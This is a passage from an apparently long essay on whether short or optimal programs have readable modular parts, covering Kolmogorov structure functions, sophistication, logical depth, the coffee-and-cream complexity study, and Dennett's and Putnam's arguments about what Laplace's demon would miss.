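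## Short programs, lookup tables and modular structure

A search through every program of a given length might find a perfect endgame player that nobody can read. How likely this is depends partly on whether short programs tend to have parts that people can understand. The effect of keeping a program short is easier to see in a game much simpler than chess.

In *Abstractions are not Natural*, Harwood imagines a 6 by 6 grid of squares, each black or white. A player sees the whole grid and can move a cursor one square at a time or flip the colour of the square under it. After a million steps, the player gets a point for every black square in the top half and every white square in the bottom half.

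### Counting the rules

Harwood compares two programs that always score the full 36 points. One has two separate rules for each square, 72 in all. For example, if the cursor is on the top left square and the square is white, the program flips it and moves on. If the square is black, it just moves on. The other program has only four rules, two for the top half and two for the bottom half, plus a few lines that define the halves.

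Harwood calls the longer program a lookup table, but it is far smaller than a table of all the states of the game. A state consists of the cursor's position and the colours of all 36 squares, so a full table would have

$$36 \times 2^{36} \approx 2.5 \times 10^{12}$$

entries. There are five possible actions, so each entry needs three bits, and the table would fill just under a terabyte. Each of the 72 rules does the work of about 34 billion entries, because it ignores the other 35 squares. Even the program that is supposed to manage without abstractions uses one.

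The player loses no points by ignoring the other squares here, because the score adds up square by square and there is plenty of time. One pass over the grid takes at most 36 flips and 35 moves, or 71 steps out of a million. If there were a bonus for finishing early, the best next move would depend on where the remaining wrong squares were, and the player couldn't find it with a rule based on only one square.

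"Top half" is a further summary, and its only advantage is that it shortens the program. On such a small grid it may not even do that. A third program, with no concept of a half, could store the desired colours as a string of 36 bits and use just two rules: flip the square if its colour doesn't match its bit, then move on. Whether this is shorter than Harwood's four-rule program depends on whether defining the halves takes more than 36 bits in the programming language. On a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 squares, the string would take a million bits and the definition hardly any more than before, so the program that uses the concept would clearly be shorter.

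The simplicity of the goal's pattern also matters. The scoring rule could reward any of $2^{36}$ patterns, and fewer than one in a thousand of them have a description more than 10 bits shorter than the 36-bit string. Harwood's other example rewards a white rim around a black 4-by-4 middle. A short program for this goal would use "rim" and "middle" but not "top half".

A commenter suggested letting both players use the same board. Each would then have to predict which squares the other would flip, and so would have a reason to learn the other's concepts. A player with unlimited memory could still record the other's habits one square at a time.

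### What brevity rewards

Suppose that only a program's length matters, not its running time, as in Solomonoff induction's weighting. Would the shortest program for a large task be modular, with parts that can each be understood and reused through a small interface?

The main reason to expect this is reuse. Suppose a program uses the same $m$-bit routine in $k$ places, and each call to the routine takes $c$ bits. Writing the routine out every time takes $km$ bits, but writing it once and calling it $k$ times takes $m + kc$. For a 1,000-bit routine called 20 times at 30 bits per call, that is 1,600 bits instead of 20,000. The world contains many cups of cooling water, so a short program that predicts all of them should describe cooling only once.

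In *Research Agenda*, the AI alignment researcher Thane Ruthenis (2025) takes this much further, arguing that the shortest lossless description of the universe would be a hierarchy that follows the programmer's rule "don't repeat yourself". Whatever several low-level variables have in common would appear once, in a variable above them. A program that compressed a huge collection of text as far as possible would therefore have to discover the regularities behind the text. Ruthenis also expects the description to build up unfamiliar concepts in small steps, because an opaque block such as a neural network would need a separate number for every parameter.

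People understand complicated things in small steps. They explain a body in terms of organs, organs in terms of tissues, and tissues in terms of cells, and each step fits into a person's limited working memory. This is good evidence that the world can be described this way, but weaker evidence that the shortest description has this form, because the shortest description doesn't have to fit into anyone's working memory.

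Reuse also gives no reason to separate a part that the program needs only once. With the numbers above, a separate routine would take 1,030 bits instead of 1,000, so the shortest program would merge that part into the surrounding code, even if a person saw a natural boundary there.

### Short programs without readable parts

When computing time is unlimited, the shortest program may be a brute-force search. Of the three ways to represent perfect chess play, the short and exact one is the program that generates the tablebase. It may well have separate parts for listing legal moves and recognising checkmate, but none of its parts represents a fortress or the opposition, which are the concepts a player would want. In Harwood's game, a search program could try all of the roughly $4 \times 10^{49}$ sequences of 71 actions and keep the one with the highest score. "Top half" would appear only in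 its scoring rule.

A short program may also reuse one part for things that people put in different categories. Cooling water, decaying radium and a discharging capacitor all follow an exponential curve, so one routine could model all three. That routine corresponds to a real mathematical pattern but not to any kind of object.

Other sharing is coincidental. A particular string of 20 bits has about a 1.5% chance of appearing somewhere in 16,000 bits of unrelated code, and a pointer to it takes about 14 bits. In a program with hundreds of 20-bit constants, a few could be replaced by such pointers, saving a few bits each if the instruction to follow a pointer is short enough. The program might then read the humidity of a room from the middle of its code for reflected light, and anyone who corrected the lighting code would also change the humidity. Programmers use tricks like this in code golf,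 where they compete to write the shortest code. Ruthenis expects some of this mess but thinks practical adjustments could deal with it.

The parts may also be hard to find. A shortest program must itself be incompressible, apart from a small constant, as the physicist Charles Bennett points out in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012). If somebody could compress a 10,000-bit program to 9,000 bits, a short decompressor followed by those 9,000 bits would be a shorter program with the same output. A shortest program therefore looks like a record of coin tosses, without regularities such as labels, repeated headers or a standard format for passing data between parts. It might still unpack into something well organised when it runs, as a compressed file can, but its shortness doesn't guarantee this.

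An extreme example is omega, the probability that a universal computer halts if coin tosses supply its program. Bennett, in *Complexity in the Universe*, describes its digits as the most compressed form of the information that settles which programs halt. An observer who knows omega's first 20 binary digits can run all programs side by side and add $2^{-\ell}$ to a running total whenever a program of $\ell$ bits halts. Once the total reaches the value of those 20 digits, no program of 20 bits or fewer that is still running will halt, because it would push the total above omega.

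A table with the same answers could have about a million entries. Each answer would have its own entry and could be looked up at once, whereas no part of the 20 digits corresponds to a particular program. As the number of digits grows, the time needed to get the answers from them outgrows any limit that a program could calculate in advance. An observer with unbounded computing power could use either, and the digits are about 50,000 times shorter.

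### Scrambling everything inside

A short program may not have readable parts, and good performance is an even weaker guarantee of them. Wentworth said on the AXRP podcast that an optimal strategy could encrypt everything on the way in and decrypt it on the way out, with what looks like "total noise in the middle". It would perform as well as a well-organised strategy, so optimality doesn't force a mind to be well organised.

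A preference for short programs discourages deliberate scrambling. If encrypting a program adds 300 bits of code, Solomonoff induction gives the scrambled program only $2^{-300}$ times the weight of the plain one. But the preference doesn't discourage scrambling that saves bits, such as the scrambling in omega.

Wentworth suspects that structure comes from some combination of "broadness and robustness". A strategy is broad if many similar settings of its parameters work about equally well, and robust if it keeps working when the data change a little. Suppose Harwood's grid grows to 8 by 8. The program with 72 rules has no rules for the 28 new squares, while the program with halves may work unchanged if it defines a half relative to the size of the grid. This advantage matters to a system shaped by evolution or training that then has to cope with something new. But an observer with unlimited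 computing power can make another table once it learns of the change.

Wentworth also distinguishes abstraction from modularity. Abstraction is mostly about how the world is organised, and modularity is about the internal organisation of a system that deals with the world. It would take a separate proof to show that a capable system has one module per natural abstraction, as one might hope. Wentworth doesn't think researchers have a good definition of modularity yet, only rough measures that count connections in a network.

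### Describing a world through its higher levels

In *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 4*, Ruthenis applies the argument from reuse to the whole history of a universe. A description could start with the high-level history, such as the formation of organisms and the rise of governments, if this follows fairly simple laws of its own. It could then add corrections that fix the low-level details. This would save bits because the same high-level fact leaves traces in many low-level variables. For two variables,

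$$H(X, Y) = H(X) + H(Y) - I(X; Y),$$

where $I(X;Y)$ is the information they share. The referee's two notebooks, which contain the same coin toss and a separate die roll each, take 3.58 bits each to describe separately. Together they take 6.17 bits rather than 7.17, because the description needs to give the coin toss only once.

A commenter objected that if the lowest-level laws are simple, the laws and initial conditions already produce the whole history, so adding anything about organisms would only make the description longer. High-level structure might help if noise kept entering the universe, because the description would then have to include the noise.

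Ruthenis first replied that high-level structure might compress the initial conditions. If the laws are reversible, a description could specify an orderly later state and run the laws backwards to reach a disorderly beginning. But the beginning might be simpler than any later state, especially if it gave rise to many branches. As with Hutter's theory of nothing, a program that produces every branch can be shorter than one that produces only ours. One simple state is enough to generate all the others, however chaotic they are. Ruthenis eventually conceded the point and offered the commenter $20.

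Ruthenis then tried a different approach, based on precision. As with the doubling map, simulating a chaotic world for longer requires more digits of its starting state. A high-level structure that appears late in the history carries information about those digits, since many small details had to be right for it to appear. If naming the structure takes fewer bits than the structure reveals about the digits, the shortest description of the starting state might refer to that later structure.

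If a fraction $f$ of the possible starting states lead to some feature, learning that the feature appears gives $\log_2(1/f)$ bits of information about the starting state. The feature shortens the description only if stating it takes fewer bits than that. For example, if half of all starting states lead to rain on a certain day, learning that it rained gives one bit, but stating it takes at least one bit, so mentioning the rain doesn't shorten the description.

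This makes the saving look doubtful for the structures Ruthenis has in mind. If galaxies form from almost any slightly uneven beginning, knowing that they exist narrows down the digits very little. Also, however starting states are described, only about one in $2^s$ can have a description $s$ bits shorter than a list of its digits, so a randomly chosen start will almost never allow a large saving. Ruthenis avoids this limit in the larger argument by supposing that some process favours histories with short descriptions, but treats that premise mainly as a way to organise ideas about which worlds to expect and doesn't insist that it is literally true.

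Exact laws can look random to someone who rounds off the state. On a closely related question, Ebtekar (2023) finds in *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics* that if microstates are sorted into cells, and the present cell alone determines the probabilities for the next one, then the number of bits needed to identify the current cell seldom falls. But nobody has a general account of which ways of sorting approximately meet this condition, so the result doesn't guarantee that higher levels with their own laws exist.

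The commenter further objected that if the digits of the starting state do have a short description, Solomonoff induction could recover them from rounded-off data, and the resulting description would probably be simpler than one that goes through the higher levels. They also thought that if worlds were selected for their high-level structure, it would be surprising that the fundamental laws are so simple.

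### A model and a position

The same commenter asked why Ruthenis wanted to count every bit of the history, noise included. An *algorithmic minimal sufficient statistic* describes only the regular part. If the world started as unstructured noise and obeys simple laws, this statistic would contain the laws and nothing about higher levels.

The idea goes back to the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, who presented a version of it in Tallinn in 1973, according to *On Kolmogorov Structure Functions* (2024). It describes a string $x$ in two parts. The first is a *model*, a finite set $S$ of strings that includes $x$, and the second is the position of $x$ in a list of $S$, which takes $\log_2 |S|$ bits. Gács, Tromp and Vitányi, in *Algorithmic Statistics*, treat the model as a summary of the "meaningful information" in the data, and *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) describes the position as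 the remaining randomness.

Suppose $x$ is a typical string of 1,000 bits, of which 300 are ones. The number 1,000 takes about 10 bits to write and so does the number 300. Ignoring the fixed instructions that every program needs, three possible models compare as follows:

| Model | Bits for the model | Bits for the position | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All strings of 1,000 bits | 10 | 1,000 | 1,010 |
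| All strings of 1,000 bits with 300 ones | 20 | 876 | 896 |
| Only the string $x$ | 896 | 0 | 896 |

The set of all strings doesn't capture the shortage of ones, so it wastes 114 bits. The set that contains only $x$ wastes nothing, but it puts all the accidental detail into the model. The set of strings with 300 ones describes the regular part as briefly as possible while still giving the shortest total. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* uses sets of this kind as its example and notes that they are the right models for most such strings. An exception is the string with all 300 ones first and the 700 zeros after them. A short program could print it, so the best model would be the set that contains only that string.

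The *structure function* records how short the total can be if the model may have at most $\alpha$ bits:

$$\lambda_x(\alpha) = \min\{K(S) + \log_2 |S| : x \in S,\ K(S) \le \alpha\}.$$

Here $K(S)$ is the length of the shortest program that lists the members of $S$ and then stops. For the string in the table, the function is about 1,010 at 10 bits, falls to 896 at 20 bits and stays there. *Meaningful Information* describes the general shape, in which the function starts near the string's length and falls until it reaches the string's Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$, after which larger models bring no improvement.

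The model size at which it gets there is the string's *sophistication*. With a small allowance of $c$ bits, the definition is

$$\text{soph}_c(x) = \min\{K(S) : x \in S,\ K(S) + \log_2|S| \le K(x) + c\}.$$

*Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) includes an early description of sophistication as the least "planning" that must have gone into a string. A million zeros and a million coin tosses both need little planning; for the tosses, the model is "all strings of a million bits". Both strings therefore have low sophistication, although Kolmogorov complexity is low for the zeros and high for the tosses.

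These definitions do for a single string what an ordinary sufficient statistic does for data with known probabilities. Gács and colleagues prove that the two notions agree with high probability. The definitions don't limit running time, so they seem to give an unbounded observer what it would need to tell structure from accident without relying on anyone else's concepts.

### Very few things are sophisticated

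The difficulty is that hardly any strings are highly sophisticated. Some are, including some that need a model about as long as the string itself. But the known examples are artificial, built to systematically rule out every simpler model, much as Putnam's sequence is built to make a predictor fail.

Vereshchagin and Shen (2016), in *Algorithmic statistics*, show why ordinary processes don't produce such strings. Suppose a random process has a short description $P$. The *randomness deficiency* of its output $x$ is

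$$d(x \mid P) = -\log_2 P(x) - K(x \mid P),$$

which measures how much regularity $x$ has that $P$ doesn't account for. The chance that this exceeds $c$ bits is at most $2^{-c}$. For 20 bits, that is less than one in a million. So if coin tosses, dice or a short simulation produced the string, the process itself is almost certainly a good model of it, and a short one. A deterministic process with a short description does no better, because a string with a short program can serve as its own model. Vereshchagin and Shen regard it as a philosophical question whether strings without a simple model ever occur in the real world.

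*On Kolmogorov Structure Functions* goes further, arguing that the structure function is flat for every string that shares little information with the list of programs that halt. If nature doesn't supply that information, which seems a reasonable assumption, no physical data would be sophisticated. The paper concludes that two-part codes are useful only with restrictions, such as those of the minimum description length principle, a practical method that compares models from a limited class.

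### Coffee and cream

Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014) ran into this problem in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* when they tried to measure the structure in a cup of coffee as cream mixes into it. At first the cream sits in a layer on top of the coffee, and at the end the cup is a uniform brown. Both states are easy to describe. In between, tendrils of cream make the cup look much more complicated. Its entropy, by contrast, rises throughout.

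Their model is a square grid in which every cell contains either coffee or cream. The cream starts in the top half. At each step, the program picks a neighbouring pair of unlike particles at random and swaps them.

Sophistication looks like the right measure, because it is low for both simple strings and random ones. But Aaronson, in *The First Law of Complexodynamics*, had already explained why it fails. If the laws are deterministic, "start here and run these laws for $t$ steps" describes the state. As with a universe that began simply, the length of this description grows only logarithmically:

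$$K(x_t) \le \log_2 t + \text{a constant},$$

apart from some smaller terms. After a million steps, $\log_2 t$ is only 20. Since the state itself can serve as the model, its sophistication can't be much higher than this.

With random swaps, the state does take many bits to describe, but the model can still be short. It can be the set of all states that the rule could produce after $t$ steps with about the same probability as the actual one. Suppose the grid has 100 cells on each side and the rule and starting state take 500 bits to describe. The grid size takes 7 more bits and a million steps take 20, so the model takes 527 bits. After a billion steps it would take 537, so it stays small whether or not the cup contains tendrils. The number of bits needed to specify the state's position within the set grows towards 9,993, the number needed to pick out one arrangement of 5,000 cream particles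 in 10,000 cells.

In this description, the position encodes both the exact shapes of the tendrils and the place of every particle. The model specifies only that the cup is a typical result of swapping particles for a million steps. The two-part code does not distinguish the tendrils from the particles inside them, though a person would say that the tendrils are the interesting part and the particles are noise.

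### Limits on time and eyesight

To find the tendrils, Aaronson and colleagues blurred the picture by replacing each cell with the average of the cells around it. They sorted the averages into mostly coffee, mostly cream and mixed, then measured how small an ordinary compression program could make the result. This *apparent complexity* rose and then fell, as they had hoped. Its peak grew in proportion to the width of the grid, and the time to reach the peak in proportion to the number of cells.

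Some of the apparent complexity came from sorting cells into categories. A tiny fluctuation could push a cell whose average lay near a boundary into the next category, which made a smooth gradient look ragged. The researchers therefore tried seven categories and let each cell move up or down by one if this made the file smaller. They also tested a version in which cream particles move independently and any number can share a cell, and proved that its apparent complexity never becomes large. They have no such proof for the version with swaps, only simulations.

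The measure depends on the choice of blur. Aaronson and colleagues defend theirs on the physical grounds that particles affect their neighbours in space and that large features are easier to see than small ones. Carroll made the second point in a comment on Aaronson's essay, adding that nobody looking at a cup will measure every molecule. Both reasons are reasonable, but the second depends on what the observer can see.

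Aaronson's *In Defense of Kolmogorov Complexity* gives an example of what a fixed blur can miss. Take any string and replace every 0 with 01 and every 1 with 10. The new string contains everything in the old one, but each pair of bits now averages one half, so the blurred version is uniformly grey. A method that searched for the best model instead of using a fixed blur would find the pattern. Aaronson warns that it might also group together variables that no person would find natural.

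Aaronson's own proposal limits computing time instead of eyesight. The model must be a program that produces random members of a set in roughly $n \log n$ steps for a string of $n$ bits. No program with the same time limit may be able to use samples from the set to describe $x$ unusually briefly. The limit on the model rules out "run these laws for a million steps" when that takes too long. Aaronson thinks that without the limit on programs that describe $x$, the measure would keep rising after the cup had mixed, because a program with unlimited time could detect that a quick model wasn't exactly right. He conjectured that with both limits the measure would be low, then high, then low again, but he had no proof.

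### Counting the steps

Bennett measures running time instead of limiting it. Let $P(x)$ be the probability that a universal computer prints $x$ and halts when coin tosses supply its program, and let $P_t(x)$ be the probability that it does so within $t$ steps. Then $x$ is *logically deep* to $t$ steps, with $b$ bits of confidence, if

$$\frac{P_t(x)}{P(x)} < 2^{-b}.$$

With $b = 20$, programs that finish within $t$ steps account for less than a millionth of the probability of $x$, so anyone who thinks $x$ arose quickly has to believe in a coincidence that unlikely.

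A row of zeros is shallow, because a short loop prints it quickly. A record of coin tosses is shallow too, because the shortest program for it copies it out. The second million digits of $\pi$ might be deep, since they look random and the known short programs for them are slow, but nobody has proved that they are. Bennett's physical example of a deep object is a fossil, which is hard to explain without a long evolution. His example of a shallow one is broken glass, whose matching edges share a great deal of information that one blow of a hammer can produce.

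A *slow growth law* follows from the definition. A fast deterministic process can't turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast random process can do so only with low probability. Age alone doesn't make an object deep, however. An old rock is shallow if a computer could quickly reproduce the changes it went through.

Bennett thinks depth explains why complexity rises and then falls. As a simple deterministic system evolves, the most plausible explanation of its state is its actual history, which gets longer. After an enormous time, the number of steps takes as many bits to write down as the state itself. A program that prints the state is then just as plausible an explanation, so the state is shallow again.

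In the comments on his essay, Aaronson doubted that depth would rise in the coffee cup, because a program given the edges of the tendrils can fill in the particles almost immediately. His view seems compatible with Bennett's because their examples differ. A short, slow program produces the pattern in Bennett's deterministic system, but chance determines the tendrils in Aaronson's cup, so no short program produces them.

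Bennett also imagines an Earth on which a deterministic generator of random-looking numbers replaces every chance event. Everything on this Earth would have a very short description, because a short program could simulate its history from the beginning. An observer with unlimited computing could therefore describe the planet, including its species, without a concept of a species. Its fossils would still be about as deep as ours, but their depth would give this observer no reason to look for a description that is quicker to compute.

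In some data, the same observer would find laws that aren't fundamental. The best two-part code for the thousand thermometer readings has the cooling law as its model and the errors as the position. But if the data were a long enough full record of a world with simple laws and a simple start, the model would be those laws. Tendrils, and perhaps trees, would then be part of what the laws produce or part of the noise.

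An observer with unbounded computing could still find the tendrils if it looked for them. It could test every program up to a chosen size and time limit, as in the search for a short endgame rule, and work out exactly what structure a slower observer would see in the cup. Somebody would have to tell it how slow that observer was, because a different time limit could give a different answer.

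## What exact prediction leaves out: goals, questions and explanations

Suppose somebody asks Laplace's demon to protect the trees in a forest. The demon can work out where every particle in the forest will be a year after any action it might take. But its forecasts are lists of particle positions and the request was about trees, so the demon can't choose an action until it has a rule for which lists count as a forest with its trees intact.

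### Trees in a list of particles

Wentworth argues in *Alignment By Default* that a model that simulates every molecule of a forest contains everything there is to know about its trees, just as the forest itself does. But the model lacks the *embedding*, the mapping that picks out which arrangements of molecules are trees. The simulation runs just as well without this mapping, so predictive power alone doesn't define what a tree is.

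An exact forecast doesn't specify which properties somebody cares about. In a toy world with ten possible microstates, each yes-or-no property corresponds to the set of microstates that have it, so there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ properties. Suppose somebody cares about the property "contains a tree", which is true of microstates 2, 3 and 7. A demon that knows the world will be in microstate 7 at noon also knows which of the 1,024 properties will be true then, but it needs up to ten more bits, one for each microstate, to pick out the set {2, 3, 7}. A real forest has vastly more than ten microstates, so picking out one of its properties could take far more bits.

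The blog post *Laplace and Mereology* (2017) asks whether the demon would need a "translation manual" to match microstates to macrostates. Perhaps the demon could find one in the brains of English speakers, since it knows their exact state. But it would first need to know which particles make up a speaker and which vibrations of the air count as the word "tree". If somebody told it this, it could calculate the rest. This instruction might be far shorter than a definition of "tree", but the demon would still need it.

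Examples are another way to supply the rule. Suppose a person labels a thousand photographs "tree" or "no tree" and sometimes mistakes a phone mast disguised as a pine for a real one. The rule "whatever this person would label a tree" fits every label, including the mistaken ones that the rule "tree" gets wrong. Wentworth discusses the same problem with data about what people want, which is always at best a proxy for what they value. A limited learner might use the intended concept anyway, because it can't model the labelling process in enough detail to predict the mistakes. An observer with unlimited computing power can model the labeller's eyes and brain, so it is more likely to learn the mistakes along with the concept.

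Human values are Wentworth's main concern. A simulation of every molecule in a group of people would predict everything they say and do about what they value, but anyone using those values as a goal would still have to find them in the simulation. Finding values seems harder than finding trees, partly because nobody knows what type of mathematical object to look for.

Neural networks trained only to predict often contain a simple embedding of trees, such as a single neuron that responds to them. Wentworth attributes this to their limited capacity, which makes them rely on natural abstractions. In 2020, he gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of such systems would also end up with a simple embedding of human values. If his explanation is right, a tree is easier to locate inside a limited predictor than inside the demon's model, even though the demon's unlimited computing gives it better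 forecasts.

### A goal about one atom

One could reply that the demon needs the concept of a tree only because the goal mentions trees, and that it can predict the forest perfectly without that concept. We can test this reply by considering a goal about a single atom.

If the carbon atoms in the forest are numbered, the demon can be given the goal of getting atom 57 as high as possible by noon tomorrow. Let $x_a$ be the microstate at noon if the demon takes action $a$, and let $G(x)$ be the height of atom 57 in microstate $x$. The demon calculates $x_a$ for every available action and chooses the action with the largest $G(x_a)$. It doesn't need to know that the atom is part of a tree. Because $G$ depends only on the atom's height, the demon will fell the whole forest if that raises the atom by another millimetre.

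The reply is right about trees, but the height of atom 57 is itself a macrovariable. When the demon compares two actions by this height alone, it ignores the rest of the forest, so it is using an abstraction, although a very easy one to define.

Even the goal of reaching one exact microstate involves a summary, because it groups all other microstates together as failures. A goal could avoid summaries only by ranking every possible microstate above or below every other, with no ties. Any other goal requires a summary, though summaries vary in how hard they are to state and whether they match anything people have a word for.

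### Martians on Wall Street

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) asks what a perfect physicist would miss about people. He distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. In the *physical stance*, we use the thing's physical make-up and the laws of physics, as the demon does. In the *design stance*, we assume that it will work as intended, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. In the *intentional stance*, we treat it as a rational agent and work out what it will do from the beliefs and desires it ought to have.

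On Dennett's view, anything whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in detail really has beliefs. He attributes an objection to the philosopher Robert Nozick. Suppose Martians are such good physicists that they can predict, days in advance, the ink marks that will record the closing Dow Jones average. They see only particles, not brokers or bids. They don't need to credit people with beliefs, just as an engineer doesn't need to credit a thermostat with them. Belief would then seem to exist only for observers too limited to predict behaviour without it.

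Dennett answers with the example of a stockbroker who orders 500 shares of General Motors. The Martians predict every movement of the broker's fingers and vocal cords. But many different movements, by this broker or somebody else, would have placed the same order and had almost the same effect on the market. Dennett says that Martians who don't notice this have "failed to see a real pattern". They are like somebody who knows every detail of one spark plug but doesn't realise that a different kind would work in the same engine.

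The missing fact is about what would have happened if the broker had moved differently, so its absence isn't a failure of prediction. The demon can find it out too, by changing the starting state so that the broker dials with the other hand, running the laws forward, and comparing the two afternoons. Because of chaos, the two futures will eventually diverge, and even the share price may differ. The two movements are therefore equivalent only for certain effects over a certain time, such as the price of General Motors that afternoon, and somebody has to specify the effects and the period of interest.

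Dennett also imagines a prediction contest between an Earthling and a Martian, who overhear Mrs Gardner on the telephone. Her husband is bringing his boss home within the hour, and she asks him to pick up a bottle of wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people in it, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction only after tracing an enormous number of events, including the car slowing down at a junction and so avoiding a collision. Dennett thinks the Earthling's success would look like magic to the Martian.

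When Dennett gave this as a lecture in Oxford, an audience member pointed out that the Martian could also predict the Earthling's prediction, since the Earthling is made of particles too. Dennett agreed, but replied that the Martian would still be baffled that a machine with so little information had produced a true sentence. That seems right only for a Martian who calculates only what actually happens. A Martian who also worked out what would have followed from other telephone calls would find that both the Earthling's prediction and what arrives in the drive change with the husband's plans.

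The blog post *Wilkins* (2012) quotes the philosopher John Wilkins, who argues that the phenomena of biology and psychology are real but relative to an observer, and that Laplace's demon "might not see any such phenomenon". Dennett, by contrast, thinks the patterns are there whether or not anyone cares to see them. They could both be right about the demon, because it can predict everything without looking for these patterns and can also find them if it looks.

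### Patterns and the cost of finding them

A decade later, *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) proposed a test for whether a pattern is real. Dennett's example is a picture of 900 dots in ten rows of ninety. Each row has ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, which makes five black bars. One can always transmit such a picture as a *bitmap*, which gives the colour of every dot in 900 bits. A pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the bitmap, whether or not anyone can find that description.

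Patterns can pass this test even when they are noisy. Suppose a quarter of the dots in the picture have the wrong colour. To list the 225 exceptions one by one, at about ten bits each, would take 2,250 bits, which is much worse than the bitmap. But an efficient code needs only

$$900\left(-\tfrac{1}{4}\log_2\tfrac{1}{4} - \tfrac{3}{4}\log_2\tfrac{3}{4}\right) \approx 730 \text{ bits}$$

for the exceptions, plus a short description of the bars. The bars are therefore still real. If half the dots are wrong, the exceptions take 900 bits and mentioning the bars saves nothing.

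Two people can use different real patterns in the same data. Dennett imagines Jones and Brown betting on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, and so makes fewer errors but has to work much harder for each prediction. Both get rich, and which pattern is better for them depends on how much they lose by an error and how much calculation they can do.

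The demon can do any calculation without effort, so it never has to accept a worse prediction to save computing. Dennett makes the same point when he ranks the three stances. Predictions from the physical stance are better than those from the design stance, which are better than those from the intentional stance, but the better predictions usually take an impractical amount of computing. An observer for whom computing is no burden should always use the physical stance.

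He illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At each step, a cell stays as it is if exactly two of its neighbours are on, turns or stays on if exactly three are, and otherwise turns or stays off. Anyone who applies this rule carefully can predict the grid perfectly, so in this world people can be Laplace's demon. They still talk about *gliders*, groups of five cells that keep re-forming one square further along a diagonal. People can build a general-purpose computer out of gliders and similar parts, and make it play chess. Someone who realised it was playing chess could often guess its next move by thinking about chess, instead of updating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps.

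Gliders easily pass Dennett's test, which requires only a description shorter than the bitmap. On a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, a bitmap of 1,000 steps takes a billion bits. If there is only one glider, its starting position, shape and direction, together with the way it moves, take perhaps a hundred bits. But the rule of the game and the starting grid also give a short description of the same history, without mentioning gliders. Both descriptions pass the test, so it gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

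A logically omniscient observer would know that both descriptions exist, since this is a mathematical fact about the grid. In that sense gliders are as real for the demon as for anyone else. But the shortness of a description matters only to somebody who has to store it, send it, calculate with it or infer it from limited data. The demon doesn't have to do any of these, so Dennett's test gives it no reason to care about gliders.

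Abbott (2007) argues in *Reductionism, emergence, and levels of abstractions* that an observer who talks only about cells would still be unable to express the theory of computation. Abbott calls this the "reductionist blind spot". Using that theory, we can show that no program can determine, for every starting grid, whether it will ever settle into a stable state. This follows from Turing's theorem about which programs halt, because arrangements of gliders can carry out any program.

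The point is partly right. "This grid never becomes stable" is a statement about cells, and a logically omniscient observer who had never heard of computers would know whether it was true. But to say what a glider computer is calculating, one has to define which groups of cells count as its symbols. Abbott accepts that equations about cells could describe the calculation if they themselves modelled a computer. So the observer can build the missing concepts out of cells, but it has a reason to do so only if it has a question about computation.

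### A square peg and a round hole

"Why?" is often such a question. The philosopher Hilary Putnam's example is a rigid board with two holes, one a square with sides of 1 inch and the other a circle 1 inch across. A rigid cubical peg with sides of 15/16 inch goes through the square hole but not the round one. The usual explanation takes two lines. The side of the peg is shorter than the side of the square hole, but its diagonal is

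$$\tfrac{15}{16} \times \sqrt{2} \approx 1.33 \text{ inches},$$

which is wider than the circle.

A physicist could instead start from the position of every particle in the peg and the board and calculate that the peg gets stuck. Putnam thought this would be a terrible explanation or none at all. Haug quotes him in *Abstraction, Multiple Realizability, and the Explanatory Value of Omitting Irrelevant Details* as saying that the explanation in terms of shape and rigidity brings out the relevant features of the situation, while the microphysical one "conceals" them. The geometrical explanation would stay the same if the peg were made of different particles, or of a continuous substance with no particles.

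In an early version of the argument, Putnam said that one can deduce the peg's behaviour from particle physics but can't explain it that way. Lugg suggested in *Putnam on reductionism* that such a deduction might explain the behaviour without being *revealing*. This distinction matters for the demon because a mass of detail buries the relevant fact only for an observer who has to search through it, and a logically omniscient observer doesn't.

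In *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, Sober (1999) extends this reply. It would be a mistake to say the peg fits because it is green, since its colour has no effect on whether it fits. The particles do affect the fit, so an account of them still explains it, though it may include more detail than Putnam wants. Putnam also held that general explanations are objectively better because finding laws is an aim of science. Sober answers that there are laws about particles too, and that depth is an aim of science as well as breadth, so the preference for one over the other is a matter of taste.

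In some cases the detail clearly helps. Suppose smoking causes cancer through one of two ingredients, $A_1$ and $A_2$, and every cigarette contains just one of them. The probability of cancer for a smoker is the weighted average

$$P(\text{cancer}) = P(\text{cancer} \mid A_1)P(A_1) + P(\text{cancer} \mid A_2)P(A_2).$$

Suppose $A_1$ gives a 20% risk and $A_2$ gives 5%, and that two thirds of smokers inhale $A_1$ while the rest inhale $A_2$. The average risk is 15%, which is wrong for every individual smoker. Knowing that a smoker inhaled $A_1$ gives a better estimate than knowing only that he smoked, and it may also matter for treatment. Ross objects that Sober's causal treatment leaves out important aspects of the original argument. She argues that a corrected treatment links the argument to a type of causal complexity that is common in biology and does cause problems for explanations in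 terms of smaller parts.

Sober also separates evidence from taste as reasons for preferring general theories. When two theories fit the data about equally well, the one that unifies more of the data will often predict better, so its unity is evidence in its favour. In Putnam's question, however, both accounts of the peg are already known to be true, so evidence no longer matters, and Sober thinks only taste is left. The evidential reason therefore matters to an observer with limited data, such as one who uses Solomonoff induction, but not to the demon.

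Haug disagrees that only taste is left. If a singer shatters a glass by singing the word "shatter", the pitch and loudness of the note explain the break, and adding what the word means makes the explanation worse. The meaning is irrelevant no matter how many ways the note could be sung. Haug makes a similar point about a ball that slides along a line without rotating. One set of equations describes its motion along the line, and another adds that its rotation is zero. Both apply to exactly the same balls, but the second includes rotation, which doesn't affect where the ball will be.

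This is a good argument that relevance is an objective matter once somebody has specified what needs explaining. It doesn't quite establish that irrelevant detail harms a reader with unlimited powers, who can tell at once which details make no difference. Sober is probably right that the demon has no reason to prefer the shorter account. But if somebody asks *which* facts about the peg made the difference, a list of every particle doesn't answer the question, even for the demon.

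### How specific a cause should be

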